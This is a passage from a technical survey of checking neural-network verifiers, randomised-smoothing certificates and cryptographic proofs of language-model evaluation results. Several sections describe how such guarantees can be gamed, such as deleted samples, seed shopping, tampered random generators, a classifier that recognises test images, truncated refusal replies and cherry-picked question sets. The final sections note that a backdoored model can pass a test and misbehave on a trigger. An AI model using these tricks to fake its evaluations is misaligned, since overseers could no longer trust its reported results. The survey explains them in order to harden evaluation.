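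The 2026 competition included a newer version of SoundnessBench with 60 queries. Vibecheck did best, with 14 UNSAT answers, 39 counterexamples and no penalty. αβ-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples but lost 150 points on one further query, and NeuralSAT received eight penalties. In the original experiments, the verifiers missed most of the planted counterexamples. Finding so many is good for the tools but makes the benchmark less useful as a test, because once a tool finds a counterexample, the query can no longer be used to check whether the tool's bounds would have been sound.

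### Formulas and networks with answers known by construction

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark is built from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, 50 that have a solution and 50 that have none. It encodes each formula as a network with one hidden layer, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete, so a counterexample exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

Vibecheck, αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA made one error, on a formula that has a solution. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation from auto_LiRPA without case splits, received 14 penalties. As elsewhere, the published table does not show whether these were for false UNSAT answers or invalid counterexamples.

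In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead build networks that are known to be robust. These networks reveal false counterexamples and, unlike attacks, show which true properties a verifier fails to prove. They cannot reveal a false UNSAT answer, because UNSAT is the correct answer for them.

One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that cannot both be inactive. A simple pair is

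r(x) = max(ReLU(x + 0.25), ReLU(-x + 0.25)).

The two inputs to the ReLUs always add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, and r(x) is never below 0.25. Each ReLU can be 0 on its own somewhere in the box [-1, 1], so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a lower bound of 0 for r(x), which is not enough to prove a positive margin. The full construction takes the smallest value over many such pairs as the score of the correct class and sets all other scores to 0. Adding pairs makes the query harder without changing the answer.

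Another construction puts a layer before the network to map the whole input box to a single point. For x in [-1, 1], the expression t + ReLU(-1 - x) + ReLU(x - 1) always equals t, so a network of any size behind this layer receives a constant input. A third construction computes the exact distance at which a network's classification first changes and sets the permitted distance just below it. This leaves almost no margin for numerical error in the verifier or in the mixed-integer program that computes the distance for the test.

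Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on their networks and report one implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. They also criticise VNN-COMP for treating a query as robust whenever no tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers have no better option for most benchmarks, but the correct answers were available for SAT ReLU. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers, where they exist, in future.

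### What tests and proofs each reveal

Certificates do not make tests with known answers redundant, as the pooling bug shows. A checker that reads the ONNX file itself and treats pooling correctly would have rejected a certificate based on the wrong bounds. But a checker like Marabou's, which starts from the verifier's own rows and bounds, could not detect that the verifier had misread the pooling layer. A test with a known answer can expose this kind of error because it covers the whole path from the file to the verdict. It also works on any verifier, including PyRAT, whose code is not public and which outputs no proofs in the competition.

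However, a test covers only the queries in it. A tool that gives false UNSAT answers on 6% of SAT ReLU networks that have a counterexample would still give none on the benchmark's 50 such networks about one time in twenty, since 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05. A clean record is also weak evidence about other kinds of network. SoundnessBench found no errors on its fully connected networks or on convolutional ones with ReLUs and no pooling, so a test set limited to those would have missed every bug in the table above.

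A certificate applies only to the query a user cares about. If Vibecheck produced one for each of its 1,947 UNSAT answers, Vibecheck's origin would no longer matter for those answers. Developers would still need tests to learn how a verifier handles other queries, because one that returns "unknown" on every hard case would never have a certificate rejected.

Ladner and colleagues list "more rigorous soundness evaluation" among their ideas for future editions, with a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce UNSAT proofs. Under such a rule, SobolBox would lose credit for its 204 UNSAT answers, and when two tools disagreed, both would have to supply evidence. Existing proof formats for complete verifiers could be used for many of the benchmarks with ReLU networks. They do not cover softmax, the function that transformers use to weigh their inputs, so nobody could yet submit a proof in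 these formats for any of ACT's 200 answers.

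## Robustness certificates based on random sampling

Randomised smoothing can produce a robustness certificate for any classifier, including a transformer, because it runs the network without analysing its layers. It adds random noise to an input many times, counts how the network classifies the noisy copies, and converts the counts into a radius. The certificate has a small, stated probability of being wrong. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for the method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the best possible formula for the radius.

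### From votes to a radius

Let f be the original network. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the class that f is most likely to return for x plus noise. The noise is Gaussian: it adds an independent, bell-curve-distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. If f returns class A for these noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, then g returns A for every input within Euclidean distance

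R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this function. For example, Φ(2) is about 0.977, so p = 0.977 gives a radius of 2σ.

The proof considers the worst network consistent with p, which has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the direction in which an attacker moves the input. With p = 0.977, the boundary lies 2σ from x. If the attacker moves x by 1.5σ towards it, x is still 0.5σ away and class A gets Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the votes. At 2σ the vote is tied. Any other network with the same p gives class A at least as many votes, so the 2σ radius holds for all of them. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius holds for all of them.

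The procedure estimates p, the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of the input to the leading class, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. It first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then classifies 100,000 new ones to count how often that class occurs. From this count it computes a lower bound that exceeds the true p with probability at most α, usually 0.001.

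If all n samples agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a class with exactly this probability would be predicted for all n samples with probability α. For 100,000 samples, the bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. If only 99,000 agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ.

More samples help only slowly. In the running example the margin is 0.25 for every input, so the network is robust at any distance, but sampling can never establish this:

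| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

More noise also increases the radius, but it makes images harder to classify.

### The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies only to g, and f may not be robust at all. Suppose that f takes a single number and is wrong only within 0.000001 of x. With σ = 1, there is a 92% chance that all 100,000 samples miss this interval, in which case the certified radius is 3.81. The certificate is correct, since g returns the right class everywhere, but f misclassifies x.

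Users therefore have to deploy g, which takes a vote for every prediction. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet photographs, a vote among 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, but on only 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote towards a tie and make the program abstain.

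Noise also lowers accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, these fell to 12% and 44%.

### Scale and cost

In 2019, smoothing was the only certification method that worked on ImageNet at full resolution. Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives this as the reason smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Later methods instead put a denoiser, often a diffusion model of the kind used to generate images, in front of an existing classifier. In these methods, f is the denoiser and the classifier together.

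*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing has so far handled larger datasets and models than exact verification, with better certified accuracy. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) considers smoothing for models that process images and text together, and says that a certificate usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of runs of the model.

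Model size alone is no longer a reason to accept a statistical guarantee, however, because *LipNeXt* (2026) extends deterministic certificates based on Lipschitz constants to models with billions of parameters. It argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes far more samples. But when all samples agree, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. If the number stays at 100,000, the radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

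Sampling takes a lot of computation at any α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between the number of samples, the risk of a false certificate and the risk of refusing a valid one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a substitute test that imitates the certificate with less computation. The method limits how often the substitute wrongly approves an input on average, which is a weaker guarantee for any particular input.

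### What a checker can learn from a log

If a developer publishes a certificate with a log of every noisy input and the class the network returned for it, a checker can recompute the lower bound and the radius from the class counts with a few lines of code. It can also rerun the network on the logged inputs to confirm the classes.

A full rerun takes as long as the original sampling, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019. Rerunning a random selection is much faster. If the developer falsified 1% of the classes in the log, rerunning 500 randomly chosen samples would have a 99.3% chance of exposing at least one false entry, provided the checker chooses them after receiving the log.

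But a checker cannot tell from the log whether the developer deleted samples. Suppose that the true p is 0.99, so the formula allows a radius of at most 2.33σ. The developer draws about 101,000 samples, deletes the 1,010 or so that the network assigned to other classes, and publishes the remaining 100,000, which all agree. The certified radius is now 3.81σ, and every published entry will pass a rerun because it is genuine.

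Publishing a seed prevents such deletions. Computers usually produce random numbers with a deterministic generator that returns the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so the checker can regenerate all the noise and detect any missing samples. The log is also smaller because it can store the seed instead of the noisy images, and 100,000 noisy ImageNet images take up about 60 GB.

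The developer can still try many seeds and publish the best run. If each run has a 0.001 chance of giving a false certificate, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 - 0.999²⁰, or about 0.02. For 1,000 runs it is about 0.63. This makes the stated failure probability meaningless, although the radius grows little. With p = 0.99, even the best of a million seeds would typically give about 2.35σ, just above the valid 2.33σ. The checker could correct for 20 runs by requiring α = 0.00005 for each, which lowers the best possible radius only to 3.72σ, but the number of runs can't be determined from the log.

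The generator can also be at fault. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) modified the default generator of the Python library NumPy by changing at most one bit in each 64-bit number. One version made all the noise positive. Among test images whose predicted class stayed the same, the certified radius more than doubled for 18%, and for one image it grew 81-fold. The team reports that the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, do not catch such attacks with their default settings. A checker would detect the change if it regenerated the noise with a clean copy of the generator, but not if it used the same modified library.

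### Who should choose the noise

Fixing one seed for everybody stops developers from choosing between runs, but they would then know the noise in advance and could train a network to do well on those samples. Computing the seed from the network file doesn't solve this, because developers could slightly change one weight to get a new seed and try again. Instead, the developer should first commit to the network, the inputs, σ and the number of samples, and only then should a public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw, determine the seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards.

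Alternatively, the checker can ignore the developer's log and draw its own noise. It must be able to run the network but doesn't need access to the weights, and its result has failure probability α whatever the developer did beforehand. This is the simplest remedy, but it gives up the goal of a certificate that takes less computation to check than to find. Nearly all the work in smoothing is sampling, so there is no difficult search whose result the checker could reuse.

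If the developer will not let others run the network, a zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the rerun. Such a proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the weights. For smoothing, it would have to cover the choice of noise and every run of the network. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, an Emory University thesis, combines verifiable randomness with proofs that the network ran correctly, but tests this only on small networks built for the purpose. *Certified but Private* (2026) aims at large networks and avoids sampling by proving in zero knowledge that a CROWN bound is correct. Neither provides a cryptographic proof of a smoothing certificate at ImageNet scale.

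### Rounded noise

Rounding errors inside the network can invalidate a verifier's proof but not a smoothing certificate. The smoothing theorem holds for any function f, so f can be the program itself, including its rounding errors. The same network on other hardware may be a slightly different f. Rounding causes difficulty earlier, when the computer adds the noise to the input.

The first reported attack is doubtful. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for counterexamples within the certified radius of a small smoothed classifier for the digits 0 and 1. They report success on up to 21.11% of images with 100 samples per vote, and on 4.79% with 10,000 samples at the same noise level. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce the result. They object that the attack tries many candidates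 and accepts any that a simple majority of samples misclassifies, so some will succeed by luck. The lower success rate with more samples fits this explanation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certificate's failure probability. They propose interval arithmetic as a fix, but demonstrate it only for linear classifiers.

Voráček and Hein give a clear example of their own. Let a = 210/255, or about 0.824, and let f return 1 if (x - a) + a equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic f always returns 1. Now suppose that a computer keeps three significant digits:

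- Adding noise of 0.0123 to a gives 0.836 after rounding. Subtracting 0.824 gives 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836 again, so f returns 1.
- Adding the same noise to 0 gives 0.0123. Subtracting 0.824 gives -0.812 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.012, so f returns 0.

The rounded sum therefore contains a trace of the original input. The theorem relies on noisy copies of neighbouring inputs overlapping, so that votes at one input give information about votes at the other, but here f can distinguish the copies. With ordinary floating-point numbers and σ = 0.5, f returned 1 for all 100,000 samples around a, but for only 46% of those around 0. The usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, although g returns a different class at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

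The trick also works on images. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 3 and perfect certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each of which has a counterexample within distance 1. A company could combine it with an ordinary network that handles all other images, much as some car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test. Neither a public seed nor a rerun would expose this, because the votes are genuine.

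Their repair rounds the noisy image to whole pixel values before it enters the network. The theorem still applies, since rounding and then classifying is just another function f. The program calculates in high precision the probability that a noisy pixel would round to each possible whole number, then uses random 64-bit integers to pick values with these probabilities, so it never adds floating-point noise. For 100,000 samples of ImageNet size, the chance that any pixel value is wrong is below 0.000004. In the example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which no longer reaches 0.

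The repair hardly changes the results for ordinary networks. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 60.0% instead of 60.2%. Certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when all images shared the same noise, and 31.7 seconds with new noise for each image. Sharing noise is legitimate, although a single unlucky draw can then affect many certificates.

Voráček and Hein must still assume a source of fair random bits and a classifier that does not remember earlier inputs. A program that returned 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on could obtain a certificate for the wrong class. A checker can guard against this by restarting the program between samples.

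## Proofs of evaluation results for language models

Developers usually judge language models by test scores. A score can mean that the model answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs of a task correctly, or that a particular model gave particular answers to the test questions. So far, researchers have proved accuracy over a whole task only for tiny models. They can prove which answers a model gave even when it has 400 billion parameters, but that proof covers only the questions asked.

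### A transformer that names the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, equally likely inputs. The team trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights. Each has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

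Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network uses. These transformers give each of the four numbers a share of their attention and then mostly copy the numbers they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the input 5, 17, 40, 38, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets almost all of the rest, so the model answers 40.

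Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a theorem that, for every model of this kind, the number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. As with the Dafny certifier for Lipschitz bounds, the theorem is proved once and then covers any set of weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

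The obvious program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion operations. A much shorter proof uses the way attention combines the numbers. On the earlier input 5, 17, 40, 38, the model is right if 40 scores higher than every wrong answer. Apart from a positive factor, the lead of 40 over any one wrong answer is a sum with one term per number in the input. If position made no difference, this sum would be halfway between the sums for 5, 5, 40, 38 and 17, 17, 40, 38. So if the model is right on both of those inputs, it is also right on 5, 17, 40, 38.

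The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are about 64³ such combinations, and the program uses the worst-case order for each. It also counts an input as wrong whenever the model fails on one of the simpler inputs related to it, so it can undercount correct answers but not overcount them.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through triples of numbers at all. They bound the parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst for each part:

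| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

Reducing the number of operations from 141 trillion to 34 million lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points, but reducing it by a further factor of 16 lowers the accuracy by another 25. The saving from the shortest proofs hardly matters when there are only 64 possible numbers. It would matter for a language model with 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words it reads and writes), because there are 10¹⁵ triples of tokens but only 10¹⁰ pairs.

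The averaging in the third row fixes the problem that made interval arithmetic so loose in the running example. Suppose that, depending on y, the two parts of a sum are either 0 and 0 ± 1, or -10 and 10 ± 1. The sum is never below -1, but bounding the parts separately gives -10 - 1 = -11. If the program first moves the average of the second part, 0 or 10, into the first part, it cancels the value there and the bound is -1.

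Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that more closely matched the simplified description of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In these models, a single pattern almost entirely explains the matrix that determines how much attention each number gets, and the remainder is about 600 times smaller. But that matrix is a product of several others, and when the team simplified each factor and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound worthless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this but makes the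 proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, more layers would make the problem worse. Their transformers have only one layer and lack the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the ordinary ReLU-like layers) that standard transformers place between attention layers.

### Measured errors in larger transformers

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attaches certificates to transformers of a more realistic size, namely GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). It rebuilds each block of a model (one attention layer with its MLP) in a simple explicit format. It then runs both versions on a few prompts and records how far their outputs differ, together with hashes of the files. A small Python program can repeat the measurement and compare the results.

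This is a replay, and it proves nothing about other prompts. The GPT-2 certificate uses two prompts, and the larger TinyLlama test uses ten, with 251 tokens in total. The rebuilt blocks in these experiments copy the original weights, so the errors measure the numerical difference between two implementations of the same block, not whether anybody understands what the block does.

BlockCert also includes a theorem, proved in Lean, that bounds the whole model's error using the errors of its blocks. If each block i is off by at most εᵢ on every input and stretches distances by at most a factor of Lᵢ, its Lipschitz constant, then the whole model is off by at most the sum of all the εᵢ, each multiplied by the constants of the blocks after it. Andric has measured the εᵢ only on the test prompts, so the theorem's first condition remains an assumption.

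The constants cause more trouble. For five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, Andric computed upper bounds between about 160,000 and 600,000, and the MLP part of each holds only for a limited region of inputs. The bound on an error of 0.002 from block 0 would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ after passing through just the other four, while the largest error Andric observed anywhere in the rebuilt model was 2.13. The worst-case bound is valid under its assumptions, but it is far too loose to limit the model's answers, let alone its accuracy on a task. Verifiers can prove local robustness for the small vision transformers in VNN-COMP, but each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

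### Committing to a model and proving what it computed

To prove a test result, a developer first has to fix which weights are being tested by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint that no other set of weights can feasibly match. One common construction, the Merkle tree, cuts the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. Changing any weight changes that last hash. To show that a piece belongs to the tree, the developer reveals the piece and one hash per level, or about 30 hashes for a billion pieces.

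The developer must then prove that the committed weights produce the published answer, and the checker should not have to repeat the calculation. Such proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking a random point almost always exposes a false polynomial. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) both build on the sumcheck protocol, which illustrates the idea well. Suppose a prover claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy sums to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

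1. The prover adds up the two cases for y and sends the result, g(x) = 2 + 7x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which g(5) = 37. The prover sends f(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The checker confirms that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 4. The formula from step 2 gives 71, and the checker confirms that f(5, 4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71.

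A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong g. The wrong g would equal the right one at no more than one point, so the prover would almost certainly have to defend another false value in the next step, and would fail in the last step. With 40 variables, the sum has about a trillion terms, but the protocol needs only 40 rounds.

In a language model, f depends on the weights, which the checker may not be allowed to see. The prover therefore supplies the value needed in step 3 and proves that it is consistent with the commitment. To avoid a live exchange, both sides replace the checker's random choices with a hash of everything sent up to that point, and the prover writes the whole exchange to a file. A zero-knowledge version also masks the values it discloses so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

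These proofs leave a much smaller chance of error than smoothing certificates do. Solberg bounds the chance that a false claim goes undetected in any given round of Sable at 2⁻¹⁰³.

The calculation also has to be exact. Floating-point arithmetic gives no single right answer to prove, since, as Solberg notes, even the number of requests the server processes together can change the result. His system and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

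### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026, together with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), FlashProve is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each token.

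The release contains a prover and two checkers, which cryptographers call verifiers although they do no searching. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main figures. The prover commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. It then processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and the fast checker, written in C++, checks it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

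The second checker is written in Lean and is slow. The team also used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol: an honest proof always passes (completeness), a false claim cannot feasibly pass (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. They also proved that the Lean checker accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The C++ checker has no such guarantee. It agreed with the Lean checker on every test proof, but it could still accept a forged proof that the Lean checker would reject. For an important claim, the Lean checker's longer running time is acceptable.

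Anthropic warns that the paper, the protocol defined in Lean and the code that runs may not all agree. If the code drew fewer random positions than the Lean protocol requires, the theorem would still be true but would not describe the code. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the intended claim by hand, and the release includes a visual tool to help. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-on project, addresses the same problem by labelling every technical claim as a definition, a proof on paper, a proof in Lean, an assumption, a measurement or an open question.

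Nobody has proved the prover correct. Soundness does not depend on the prover, as with verifiers that produce certificates, so the customer can rely on the checker. But the provider relies on the prover to keep the weights secret. A prover that reused its random masks could leak weights in proofs that every checker accepts. The time taken to produce a proof may also reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

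The same division applies to code that an AI wrote. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits its model Claude with the system's improvements. Claude's changes to the prover do not threaten soundness. But Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Claude helped to optimise the verification software, which users must trust if they run only the C++ version.

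### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose each question and its answer fill one request of 1,024 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, proving the whole test takes about 2.6 hours on one H100. The proofs take up 18.8 GB, and checking them one after another takes 4.7 hours. The checker gains little from using 24 threads on one proof, so it is better to check 24 proofs at once, each on its own thread. If these parallel checks do not slow each other down, the whole set takes about 15 minutes.

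As with a smoothing log, an auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of the published answers. Proving 50 answers takes about eight minutes, and would almost certainly expose a developer who had made up 100 of the 1,000. But if the developer had made up only 20, which could raise the score by two points, the sample would include none of them about a third of the time.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token to which the whole-number model gives the highest score after the text in the window. This suits multiple-choice tests with one-letter answers. For longer answers, an optional policy checks every token of the reply, and Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed. Solberg notes that this policy is looser because it also accepts tokens that were not the highest-scoring, within limits the user sets. Acceptance under this policy does not show how the provider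 generated the text.

The test must also run on the whole-number model. When the team scored 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model, none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. This is expected, because on two sets of Wikipedia text, the first choices of the whole-number and 16-bit models differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the differences were independent at a rate of 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than one time in a thousand.

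The two versions can still get similar scores. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers ran no such tests. A proved score is the whole-number version's score, so it applies to the model customers use only if the provider serves them that version.

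The systems differ mainly in speed and in how much of a reply they cover:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 | one, or the whole reply under a looser rule |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | the whole reply, including where it stops |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | the whole reply |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | the whole reply |

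These speeds are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and different lengths of text. According to Infobae, Anthropic's report also includes two other systems. VerInf took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, and the company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second for another model but has not published its code.

Sable accepts inputs of up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 1,024 for FlashProve, and can prove that the model sampled its words at random from a seed stated in the claim. But its proofs are larger (about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens) and not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a developer's secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 tests of 1,000 questions each, so he recommends the system for models with public weights and for auditors.

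### What a proved score leaves open

The proof ties the answers to a commitment, not to a named model, so Ticong warns that users must get the commitment from somebody they trust to vouch for the model's identity. If they accept it from the service they are checking, the service can commit to any model it likes. If there is a reliable register of commitments and customers also get proofs, a developer can no longer have an expensive model tested and sell a cheaper one under the same name. *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out this use because an auditor could tell whether the deployed model is the one that outside evaluators tested.

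Developers can still choose which results to publish. Suppose a model would answer 80% of all suitable questions correctly, and the developer draws 20 separate sets of 1,000 questions. The best set would typically give about 82.4%, and every answer would have a valid proof. To prevent this, as with the random seeds in smoothing, the developer should commit to the model before an outsider chooses the questions and their wording, and a missing proof should count as a wrong answer. Even then, a score of 80% on 1,000 questions is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

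Solberg points out that FlashProve also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short, because the shortened reply is itself valid. In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a developer could cut a reply after "I can't help with that" and leave out the instructions that followed. Sable prevents this by including the rule for when the model stops in what it proves.

Contaminated questions are ones the model saw during training. If a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 80%, and the proof is as valid as it would be for a model that never saw the questions. The commitment helps rule out contamination, because a model cannot have trained on questions written after the developer published the model's fingerprint.

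The proof does not cover the grading, although faulty grading is easier to discover because anyone who has the answers can grade them again. In Andric's experiments on refusals, a reply to a harmful request counts as correct if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" and no harmful keywords. "Ransomware" is one of the keywords, so "I cannot help you write ransomware" counts as a failure even though it is a refusal. If another language model does the grading, a developer could also prove what that model answered, but not that it judged correctly.

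Finally, the proof covers only the inputs on the test. A model with a backdoor can answer all 1,000 questions normally and behave differently when an input contains the trigger. Proofs also can't yet cover tests in which a model works for hours with other software, because these tests need far more than 1,024 tokens and depend on what the other programs return. A valid proof of a high score is not useful if the test measures the wrong thing.

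### Rerunning the test or trusting the hardware

An auditor who has the weights does not need a proof, because they can rerun the test. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running Llama 4 Maverick on the same texts with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which takes around two minutes for the whole test. This comparison covers only reading prompts, and writing long answers takes longer. Rerunning the test therefore takes less time than checking the proofs, although it needs enough GPUs to hold the model. Verifiers produce certificates to save the checker a long search, whereas these proofs are meant to let people check a result without access to the weights.

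A rerun in floating point may not reproduce every word, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and every token after it. The auditor then has to compare scores instead of texts, or use an approximate method. TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, stores hashes of features of the model's internal values, and someone with the model can use them to test statistically whether a claimed calculation was run. An outsider without the weights can send the questions to the provider's public service, but cannot tell which model replies.

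A third approach uses trusted hardware. A special chip records which software a machine has loaded and signs a statement about it, which lets outsiders check that the test ran with the approved program and weights. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes this as already in production, with Google's Private AI Compute as one example. The model can run in ordinary floating point and on texts of any length, without taking 72 times the GPU time. But the signature shows only that the calculation ran in a measured environment. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software the chip measured. They also have to trust that the chip's signing keys are secret, because anyone who extracts a key can sign results for tests that never ran.

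## Whether the certified property is the one that matters

Even a flawless checker can only confirm the property it is given. Someone has to choose that property and write it down, and researchers disagree about whether people can do this for AI systems that act in the physical world.

### Proving an AI safe in a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out an ambitious plan for checked proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

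- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

An untrusted AI can search for the proof and even help to write the model, because a small program checks the proof and people review the model. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims for a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act in a limited field, such as balancing an electricity grid, only if the AI's plan comes with a checked proof.

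The car in a crosswind that Daggitt and colleagues verified is a small example of the plan. In its world model, the wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and its specification requires the car to stay within 3 units of the middle of the road. The worst cases in the proof add up to exactly 3. If the wind can shift by 1.5, the sum is 3.5 and the car may leave the road, although the proof is still valid.

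### The case against

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this weakness makes formal verification unworkable against the threats people worry about most. A proof is about a symbolic model, so it applies to the world only as far as that model is accurate. Engineers have good equations for a car, but proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything dangerous would require a model that predicts what a given sequence does inside a human body, and nobody has one. Even with perfect equations, the proof would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could collect. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous itself.

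Some properties are also difficult to specify. "Within 3 units of the middle" is already a formula, but any formula that replaces "does not manipulate the user" will allow some manipulation or forbid some honest persuasion.

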